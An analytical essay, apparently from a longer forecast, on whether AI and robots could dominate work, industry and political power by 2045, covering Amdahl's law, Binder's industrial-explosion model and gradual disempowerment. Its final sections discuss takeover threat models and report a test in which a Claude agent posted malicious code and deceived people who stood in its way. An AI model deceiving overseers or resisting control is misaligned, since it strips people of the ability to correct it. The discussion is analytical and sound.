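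Safety is one limit on how fast organisations adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who is likely to commit a crime. Most of these systems still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that developers miss. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

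Another limit is knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which supplier always delivers late. An AI system has to learn this within each organisation, and privacy rules may stop it from using what it learned in one organisation at another.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline adoption figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but their use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The argument about hours still looks sound two years later, but their claim that AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering has aged badly, now that agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them.

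Critics doubt that the past is a good guide at all. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. Both sides would expect a slow start. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people moved to mental work when machines replaced physical work, and asks where they would go if machines replaced mental work too.

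AI may also spread faster for more practical reasons. OpenAI can give a new model to all its users in a day, and AI use passed 50% of American employees in under four years, while home computers took 23 years to reach half of households. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account, and that making software available is different from changing how people work. The hours data support them so far. Robots benefit less from quick software distribution because someone still has to build each one.

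AI coding agents can also speed up adoption by doing much of the work of connecting new programs to a firm's old systems, which used to take programmers months. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with such agents. However, about 20% said that running costs had limited their use of AI. Coding agents also can't resolve disagreements between managers, such as which department should lose staff.

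New firms can avoid the conversion problem by building their work around AI from the start. Allen cites research showing that younger firms are active users of AI and that the number of AI-related start-ups jumped in 2023. But firms less than twenty years old employ roughly a third of American private-sector workers, so even if every firm founded from now on were fully automated, machines would do no more than half of all work by 2045 if those firms grew at a normal rate. To pass half, new firms would have to take customers from old ones unusually fast, or scare the old firms into converting.

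### Weak links

Suppose a firm automates most of a job but not all of it. If machines do a share a of the work k times as fast as before, and the rest takes as long as ever, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − a) + a/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If machines do 90% of a job 100 times faster and the other 10% is unchanged, the whole job gets done 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9, times faster. Even infinitely fast machines would raise that only to 10.

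| Share automated, at 100 times the speed | Whole job goes faster by |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to a whole economy. They call tasks "weak links" when more of one cannot make up for too little of another, in the way that extra architects do not help a builder who has no electricians. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, and tasks are weak links when σ is below 1. If machines took over tasks that make up a share s of the economy and did them infinitely well, output would be multiplied by:

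(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at half of all paid labour, roughly the mental half. That work makes up a third of the economy, yet total output would rise by less than a fifth.

That result assumes that nobody changes jobs. If all the displaced office workers moved to the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the same model would give a gain of nearly 50%. Many could not retrain that easily, so the true gain would probably fall between the two figures. Both gains are large, but much smaller than the word "infinite" suggests.

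Weak links also explain how automation can leave people employed. When machines do 90% of a job, the same output needs only a tenth of the labour, but the work becomes much cheaper, so customers may buy more of it. In 2017 two Oxford researchers put the chance of automation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. According to the National Academies, employment in those services then grew by 19% in seven years, and it had doubled since 1990 despite decades of accounting software.

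Automating the last 10% would change this. The example job would go from 9 times as fast to 100 times, a bigger jump than the first 90% brought. It would also no longer need people, however much customers bought. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found the same pattern for a whole economy, with most of the extra output arriving near the end. Firms would have a strong reason to automate the last human tasks, because those tasks would make up nearly all of the remaining cost. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

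Machines could dominate work sooner than that. The job in the example would meet the test at 90%, even if every worker stayed employed. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people did 67% of all tasks in the American private sector in 1950 and 19% in 2023, so the human share shrank by about 1.7% a year. At that rate, machines would take over about 28% of today's human tasks by 2045. Taking over half by then would require about twice that rate.

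These figures are rough because the two economists got them by asking ChatGPT when machines took over each task, a measurement they call "heroic." If automation was actually half as fast, a case they also tested, its pace would have to quadruple. Still, doubling the pace requires much less than automating everything, and AI can now do kinds of mental work that no earlier machine could. Judging by adoption alone, AI and robots could plausibly dominate work in rich countries by 2045, but low wages make this harder to achieve worldwide.

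### Work that people may want done by people

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class, comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, and playing professional sport. Rewiring is hard for robots, but few homeowners care who does it, so people will lose that task once a robot can do it cheaply. Sport is different because audiences pay to watch human effort. People still watch human chess champions play each other, even though computers have beaten the best players since the late 1990s.

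Most services fall between the two, and customers' preferences may depend on the price. Travel agents and lift operators offered a personal service too, but most customers gave it up when the alternative was cheaper or quicker. A parent who would never leave a child with a robot for an evening might accept one that watches the cot while a person sleeps next door.

Human service also becomes more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. A hairdresser serves about as many customers a day as fifty years ago, but salons have to pay enough to keep staff from leaving for better-paid jobs. The economist William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and hairdressers' pay has roughly kept up with the wider economy since. In a heavily automated society, people could therefore spend a growing share of their income on human company and care, which would support many jobs. New kinds of work would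 create others. More than 60% of American workers are in job specialties that did not exist in 1940, according to research cited by the National Academies. That is far more encouraging than Vardi's 0.5%, but the figure covers a much longer period and counts new specialties within old industries.

But customers' preference for dealing with a person protects too little of today's work to stop machines from dominating it on that basis alone. Health care, education, hotels, restaurants and leisure employ about a third of American workers. If customers insisted on a person for half of what those workers do, people would keep about 17% of all tasks, and machines could still take over most of the rest.

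## Robots that build robots: how fast automated industry could grow

The projections so far all extend growth that depends on human workers. A company that wants to build more robots can buy more steel and machine tools, but it can't manufacture more miners, welders and engineers. If machines did those jobs too, factories could produce their own workforce, and each expansion would make the next one bigger. This feedback is the fourth link between a trend and a dominated society, and it could make growth faster than any rate measured so far.

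The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in roughly 23 years. The stock of industrial robots doubles in about eight years. Economists who study automation often call growth "explosive" when output rises by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years. By some estimates, fully automated industry could grow even faster.

### From AI managers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the feedback loop in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. They expect the loop to start after AI has automated much mental work, which is easier to automate than physical work. They also expect it to run more slowly than AI's own improvement, because building millions of robots takes years. They divide it into three stages:

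1. AI directs human workers. It follows their movements through cameras and microphones, advises each of them and plans the work of whole factories.
2. Robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robots and more factories.
3. Nanotechnology takes over, with machines far smaller than today's. Small machines could copy themselves faster, as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

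Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could, by itself, raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three gains: workers become twice as productive, better organisation triples what firms produce, and the number of manual workers doubles as office staff change jobs. The gain from organisation looks too high. A top firm may owe its lead to a good location or product, which AI can't give to all its competitors. Reorganising can also be slow, as it was when factories took decades to adapt to electric motors. With lower gains of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise 4.5-fold.

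They estimate in two ways that robot factories could double in number in about one year. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers held physical capital worth about twice the value they added that year, so if they made nothing but more capital, they could double it in about two years. If they ran day and night and were better managed, they might need a year or less.

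Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts from how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked around the clock, twice as productively as a labourer on $40,000 a year, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that back in five months. But to double the number of robots that fast, makers would have to build new factories in weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. They then lower it to about one year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

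The agreement between the two routes is only modest support, because both use today's prices, which would change completely in such an economy, and both assume that machines can already do every job.

### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, replaced these rough ratios with detailed American data in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). The method relies on input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points, as Binder (2026) recounts in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

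The calculation has five steps:

1. For each of 398 industries, take from the 2017 tables what it buys to make a dollar's worth of output. A carmaker buys steel, for example, and a steelmaker buys ore and electricity.
2. Add the buildings and equipment each industry needs to produce that dollar's worth every year, including a share of roads, water pipes and public power stations.
3. Subtract wear. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2% to 4%.
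4. Replace all workers with the products of two new industries, robots and computing. A robot body costs $30,000. A server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and does the thinking of about 130 workers.
5. Let people consume nothing, turn all the remaining output into new buildings and machines, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

In symbols, the last step finds the growth rate g that satisfies:

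x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry, A holds the materials each one uses per dollar of output, D the replacements for worn-out capital, and B the buildings and machines. The equation means that everything industry makes goes into materials, replacements or growth. For an economy with a single industry, it reduces to:

g = (1 − a − d) / b

If industry uses 50 cents of materials and needs 80 cents' worth of machines per dollar of output, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year, then the growth rate g is (1 − 0.5 − 0.08) / 0.8, or 0.525 a year. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g, or 1.3 years.

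With free labour and factories running as they do now, the American data give a growth rate of 0.61 a year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder repeated the calculation with coarser data for 18 industrial countries. After leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures were unreliable, the average doubling time was 1.3 years, so the result is not specific to American industry.

No real economy grows like this, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Building many more factories would also be pointless today, since nobody would be free to staff them. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% now, and construction almost 20%, compared with 4.7%.

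### What costs, delays and consumption do to the result

Binder then made the model more realistic one assumption at a time. This table gives the doubling time in months, and each row includes the assumptions of the rows above it. "Emergency" means every plant works day and night, as in wartime, but still stops for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Factories run as now | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
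|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New buildings and machines take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The cost of robots hardly affects the result because robots would make up only 1.4% of output. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the emergency figure in the second row would rise from 11 months to 18. Errors in the price of a humanoid therefore matter much less here than to a company deciding whether to buy one.

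Delays matter more, because tying up money for L years effectively multiplies the cost of a building by e^(gL), where g is the economy's growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a six-month wait makes the building about a third more expensive. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories take one to two years to build, but materials arrive gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary factories, though probably not for chip plants.

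Consumption makes the largest difference, raising the emergency doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.2. Even that assumes unusual thrift, with people reinvesting more than half of what they could otherwise consume. If they reinvested only a fifth, output would double about every six years. Binder argues that rivalry would keep saving high. If two equal countries could both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice as much industry after two years. Governments that fear each other would therefore have a strong motive to reinvest, but voters who had just lost their jobs might prefer to spend the proceeds.

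### Metals, oil and electricity

A machine economy needs a great deal of metal. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is the bulk metal most likely to limit growth. The average copper content, or grade, of mined ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take roughly as much copper as people have ever mined, and would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to about 0.37%. Expanding the stock to ten times its present size would lower it to about 0.15%. Below about 0.1%, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting it takes 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

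Engineers could avoid much of this problem by using aluminium, which most overhead power lines already use. An aluminium cable has to be thicker to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Binder estimates that costlier metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Oil is a much firmer limit. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that doubling the capital stock would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. A large expansion would therefore have to run mainly on electricity.

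Switching to electricity slows growth because solar farms, batteries and reactors need more capital than fossil-fuel plants. With solar power and four-hour batteries at the prices expected for 2030, the figure in the second row of the emergency column would rise from 11 months to about 18. The table's 2.2-year figure includes only part of this slowdown. If building delays and consumption slowed a solar economy in the same proportions, its output would double about every 3.4 years.

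### The first doubling takes longest

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces too many consumer goods and services, such as sofas and haircuts, and too few machine tools for rapid growth. Binder modelled the shift between the two mixes with a simpler table of 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at or above its present level.

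In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start small. Energy is the slowest of the important industries to grow, since it is already large and needs expensive facilities. Energy production cannot double in the first two years, even if investors put everything they can into growth. With realistic building delays, it takes about four years to double and another two to double again, according to Binder. The number of robots grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

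Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, reports in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) that world electricity demand is growing by 3.6% in 2026, a rate that would double it in about 20 years. The IEA also forecasts that global electricity use will nearly double by 2050, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IEA Report*, so the agency evidently expects no industrial explosion before then.

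In this rough illustration of how much the starting date matters, output takes four years to double after full automation, then doubles every 2.2 years (the emergency figure with consumption). If full automation arrives at the start of 2035, output at the start of 2045 will be 2 × 2^(6/2.2), or about thirteen times its starting level. The table adds a faster case, in which people reinvest everything after the first doubling, and the slower solar case.

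| Full automation arrives | Doubling every 1.2 years | Every 2.2 years | Every 3.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 64 times | 13 times | 7 times |
| 2040 | 3.6 times | 2.7 times | 2.5 times |
| 2043 | less than double | less than double | less than double |

This combines results based on different assumptions. The four-year figure measures energy output during the change, while the later doubling times come from an economy that has finished changing and may save at a different rate. The results also apply to the United States, and the rest of the world might start later. But in every column, delaying full automation from 2035 to 2040 removes most of the growth by 2045, and full automation in 2043 would not change industry's size much by then.

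The number of robots could grow faster than total output. In Binder's model, it reaches hundreds of millions about eight years after full automation if plants run day and night. Doing half of today's physical work might take about 330 million humanoids. To supply that many by 2045, full automation would have to arrive by about 2037, unless ordinary production had already built most of them.

### Power for the data centres

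The power supply for AI already shows some of the strain that Binder's model predicts. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, twice as much as now. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) traces the figure to a scenario based on governments' stated policies. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports $4 trillion of spending and 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running constantly at full capacity, those sites would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, most of the expected increase.

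Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, so reaching 1,000 in 2030 would require growth of about 16% a year. If that growth continued until 2045, they would use almost 9,000, more than a quarter of the electricity the world uses now. Demand from AI-focused data centres is growing much faster, and rose 50% in 2025, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

Money alone has not sped up the build-out much. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on producing oil and gas, yet the International Energy Agency's (IEA) central forecast for 2030 has barely moved since 2025. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes this to shortages, with years-long waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Some developers avoid the wait for a grid connection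 by installing their own gas generators, which could supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

Whether this much electricity could run an automated economy depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. In Binder's central case, one server draws 12 kilowatts and replaces 130 workers. An extra 500 terawatt-hours a year would run about 4.8 million such servers, enough to replace more than 600 million workers. But plausible estimates of the human brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000. If replacing a person took a hundred times as much computing as in the central case, the same electricity would replace only about 6 million workers, and the capital for each would cost about $330,000 instead of $3,300. Binder tested costs ten times as high as in the central case, but not a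 hundred times.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Binder's model holds technology fixed, so the doubling time never shortens. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to shorten as manufacturers gain experience. They guess, based on the record of other industries, that robot numbers will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles.

If each doubling takes one year at first, and that time halves after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total never passes six years, however many doublings are added, so the formula gives infinitely many robots within six years. Something must stop the process before then. Forethought uses biology to estimate a speed limit. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it suggests that machines able to rebuild an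 economy might eventually do so in days or weeks. This shows only that living things can multiply that fast, and nobody knows how to build a factory that reproduces as they do.

Inventions also get harder to find, which could cancel the gains from experience. The growth model of Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) addresses this by treating research as a network, in which progress in one field, such as chip design, makes research in another, such as software, more productive. The idea can be simplified to a single loop. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of technology, and each doubling of technology brings m doublings of effort. Progress speeds up if:

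r × m > 1

If r is 0.5 and m is 1, an initial doubling of technology leads to another half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, for a total approaching two doublings. If automation raises m to 3, because machines can do the research and also earn the money to build more machines, each round is 1.5 times as large as the last. Linked loops can sustain one another even if each would fade on its own. The outcome depends on r and m, which economists have to estimate from periods when people did the research.

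The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises the growth theory behind the forecasts of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu. Much of the dispute is over constant returns, the assumption that twice as many machines produce twice as much. If output instead rose with capital K according to K^0.8, a tenfold increase in capital would multiply output by only 6.3 and lower the growth rate by 37%.

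Binder's recipes also have constant returns, apart from the adjustments for mining and fuel. This is defensible for a second steelworks built to the same plans as the first. It is less convincing for land near ports, cooling water or the officials who approve power lines, because these do not double when the number of machines does. Even so, the foundation's essay predicts "a step-change increase in the pace of change", so it agrees that change will accelerate but disputes by how much.

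### Would it happen?

The most important premise is full automation. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to AGI, and that attempts to automate Binder's own job had failed. But the loop only needs machines that can do construction, mining, power generation and manufacturing, not ones that can replace lawyers or babysitters.

A few missing skills would not stop growth immediately either. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. This assumes that workers are interchangeable, which is doubtful given the weak links between tasks. If the remaining task were repairing chip-making machines and only a tenth of the other workers could learn it, production could grow only a little under threefold before reaching that limit.

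Chips are a likely place for such a shortage. Binder models a closed economy, but American companies get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A country that wanted to grow on its own would first have to copy that supply chain, which includes some of the world's hardest manufacturing.

Limited demand is a weaker objection. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so even the thirteenfold expansion would not obviously produce more than people want. But people would still need money to buy it, and many would no longer earn wages.

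Governments could also refuse to allow the expansion. In February 2026 residents of Johor in Malaysia, one of the largest data-centre hubs, protested against the industry's use of water, and Eco-Business describes growing opposition elsewhere over electricity prices and land. Binder replies that a ban would have to be global and permanent, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This argument is persuasive about the long run. Binder also calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error", since AGI might arrive in 2030 or 2050. But in a forecast to 2045, a five-year delay reduces the expansion from thirteenfold to less than threefold.

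Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. That is fair, and Binder partly concedes it, writing that the usual forecast of slow growth amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". The model is good evidence that factories could physically multiply that fast, but it doesn't estimate when the necessary robots will exist.

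A tenfold expansion by 2045 would need full automation by about 2035, followed by a build-out close to the model's speed. If full automation by then had a 20% chance, and a build-out that fast had a 40% chance once it happened, the expansion would have an 8% chance, just short of plausible. Both inputs are judgements, and raising each by ten percentage points would give 15%. A smaller effect is easier to believe, because robots already work in factories that make robots, and partial automation could plausibly speed up production well before machines can do every job.

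The start of an industrial explosion would show clearly in the national accounts. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder models, machinery and construction make up more than a third of output, against less than 6% in the United States today. Data centres have raised spending on both, but if machinery is still near 1% of American output in the mid-2030s, the thirteenfold expansion will not happen by 2045.

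## Doing the work and holding the power

People can direct an economy without working in it. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the shares of the world's listed companies. It invests for 5.6 million Norwegians, hardly any of whom work at those companies, but they elect the parliament that oversees the rules on what the fund may own. The fund sold its tobacco shares under those rules. If robots replaced every worker in the companies, Norwegians would still have their shares and their votes.

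Machines could therefore do most of the work without controlling society, as long as people can still reverse the machines' decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between delegating decisions, which people do routinely, and giving up the power to change the goals and the rules. People could lose that power slowly, by handing over one decision after another, or abruptly, if AI systems with aims of their own took control.

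### Handing over decisions little by little

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 officials who each decide five claims a day. It buys software that works faster and makes fewer mistakes, and keeps 20 officials to check the results. Each now has 250 claims a day, or less than two minutes per claim. They approve nearly everything, which is reasonable while the software is better than they are. But after ten years hardly anyone knows how to decide a claim without it, and a minister who wanted to switch it off would first have to train about a thousand people.

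Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of reasoning to a whole civilisation. Their argument has six premises:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
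3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results can drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company that grows rich from AI can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

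The argument depends mostly on the second premise. A government that depends on its workers' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that relies on human soldiers has to worry that they will refuse orders. AI could weaken both constraints. In rich countries, roughly half of tax revenue comes from income taxes and social contributions, mostly on wages. If wages fell to half their present share of the economy and tax rates stayed the same, those taxes would bring in only about a quarter of the old total revenue. To make up the difference, the state would have to raise 50% more from all other sources, including the profits of AI companies.

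Oil states already fund themselves largely without taxing their workers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people. It overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both are high-income countries. They are better evidence that a government can be generous to its citizens and still give them little political say. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Established democracies may therefore withstand the loss of wage taxes better than the paper implies, although Norway has always needed its people as officials, police and soldiers.

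*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI, accepts that AIs may come to control much of the economy, but argues that people will still have the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this power would mean much if politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Similarly, British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, though he has no say in how much they collect. But it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution for British kings to lose their power, so the comparison also suggests that people who are losing power tend to fight.

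Tom Davidson, who also worked on the industrial explosion, makes a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that culture has so far had to keep people productive, and that this limit would disappear if AI made human labour obsolete. But he thinks gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI disobeys or a small group of people seizes power. If AI systems did what their owners wanted, the owners could ask for warnings and have the systems invest on their behalf. This is a strong reply for people who own assets. It helps much less if a ministry's AI serves the ministry as an institution and no particular person can redirect it.

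Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Opposition is already visible in a Reuters/Ipsos survey, cited by Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, which found that 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community. Resistance makes a smooth slide less likely, but it could fail, or succeed only in countries that then fall behind their rivals.

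The argument gives good reasons to expect pressure towards delegation, but we can't tell from it how fast delegation would happen. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Until someone tracks such measures regularly, most of the evidence will come from individual cases.

### Decisions that software already makes

Some governments let software make decisions about people well before language models existed. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018, and the government scrapped it the next year. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and wrongly claimed about 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more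 than 400,000 people. The government repaid them after a court challenge. People ended both systems, but it took four or five years, and their rules were simple enough for a lawyer to explain to a judge.

Finance delegates more, because prices change faster than people can react. Algorithms place most orders on American stock exchanges, within limits that people set. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. In May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes and began to recover after software at a Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. No person could have timed that pause, but people had written the rule that triggered it and could change it the next day.

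In management, companies mostly use software to monitor staff and schedule their work. An OECD survey published in 2025 found that 90% of American managers worked at firms that used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff, compared with 40% in Japan. Few of these tools can dismiss anyone, though Uber's came close. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ruled that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to remove drivers was little more than symbolic.

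AI companies may hand over the most work to AI. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Deciding what to build is a separate job from writing code, but Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI to do most of their research too. People would eventually read results and review reports, much like the 20 officials left in the benefits office.

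### How often people overrule software

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group, found that job centre clerks changed the program's choice in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. By contrast, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that hospital doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of automated drug-safety warnings. People evidently don't defer to computers by nature. Many of the warnings were irrelevant and a doctor could dismiss one with a click, whereas the clerks had little time and some feared trouble with their supervisors.

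People don't always catch the software's mistakes. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed medical and other studies in 2012 and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. But a 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania were less likely to follow a family's risk score when a fault had made it wrong. The staff could also see the families' records, so they could check the scores against them.

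Skill can fade when people stop practising. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may explain part of the fall.

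Overruling a computer often makes the decision worse. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Results like this give managers a good reason to stop paying for human review. But reviewing decisions also preserves the knowledge people would need if the software were pursuing the wrong goal, and counting ordinary mistakes doesn't measure that benefit.

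### AI systems with aims of their own

An abrupt loss of control would not require decades of delegation. The usual argument is that developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores, and a system that learns to score well does not necessarily share their aims. Whatever its aims, it could pursue them better with more resources and could not pursue them if switched off, so it may have a reason to resist control. If it is also far better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion, they may be unable to stop it.

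Some evidence supports the first step. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code and then deceived the people who stood in its way. The agent was trying to complete a task people had set it, so the case is better evidence of recklessness than of a wish for power.

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began his lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that even a president could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

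A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". A 10% annual risk compounds to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³), while a 50% risk over three years implies about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the lower one allows for a slowdown. He put the risk without precautions well above 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

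He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his risk estimate of more than 10% implies that superintelligence, if it arrived, would have more than a 30% chance of taking over within that year. His estimate therefore assumes both very fast progress and poor control. Someone who accepted the 30% but gave superintelligence only a 5% chance of arriving within the year would put the risk at 1.5%.

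Patel's evidence that AI is advancing quickly is stronger than his evidence that it is poorly controlled. He points to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI produced in about a month, and to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has accelerated. On control, he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence, a claim nobody can test yet. He also thinks AI companies' security is so weak that a rival could steal their methods, which would make it harder to slow down later. He spoke as a private citizen, and admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training methods until their security is better.

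In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker separates the work of making AI safe from predictions of doom. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people have this desire because of how they evolved. That is a good reply to anyone who assumes that clever machines will be ambitious, but a weaker one to the argument from training, in which a machine seeks power only because power helps with some other aim.

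In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI as a separate species. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, which companies can limit with ordinary measures such as restricted access and audits. This works as long as companies are willing to keep those limits, but competition pushes them to loosen them because an agent with more access can do more work.

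In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but the story could still be true, and Christiano is asking the industry to stop part of its work.

Averaging can't resolve a disagreement this deep, but giving Christiano's estimate little weight still leaves a sizeable risk. Suppose development continues at full speed. Someone who thought his 50% estimate had a one-in-five chance of being right, and otherwise saw no risk at all, would put the chance of a takeover by late 2029 at 10%. That meets the threshold for plausible, and it leaves out the fifteen years between then and 2045.

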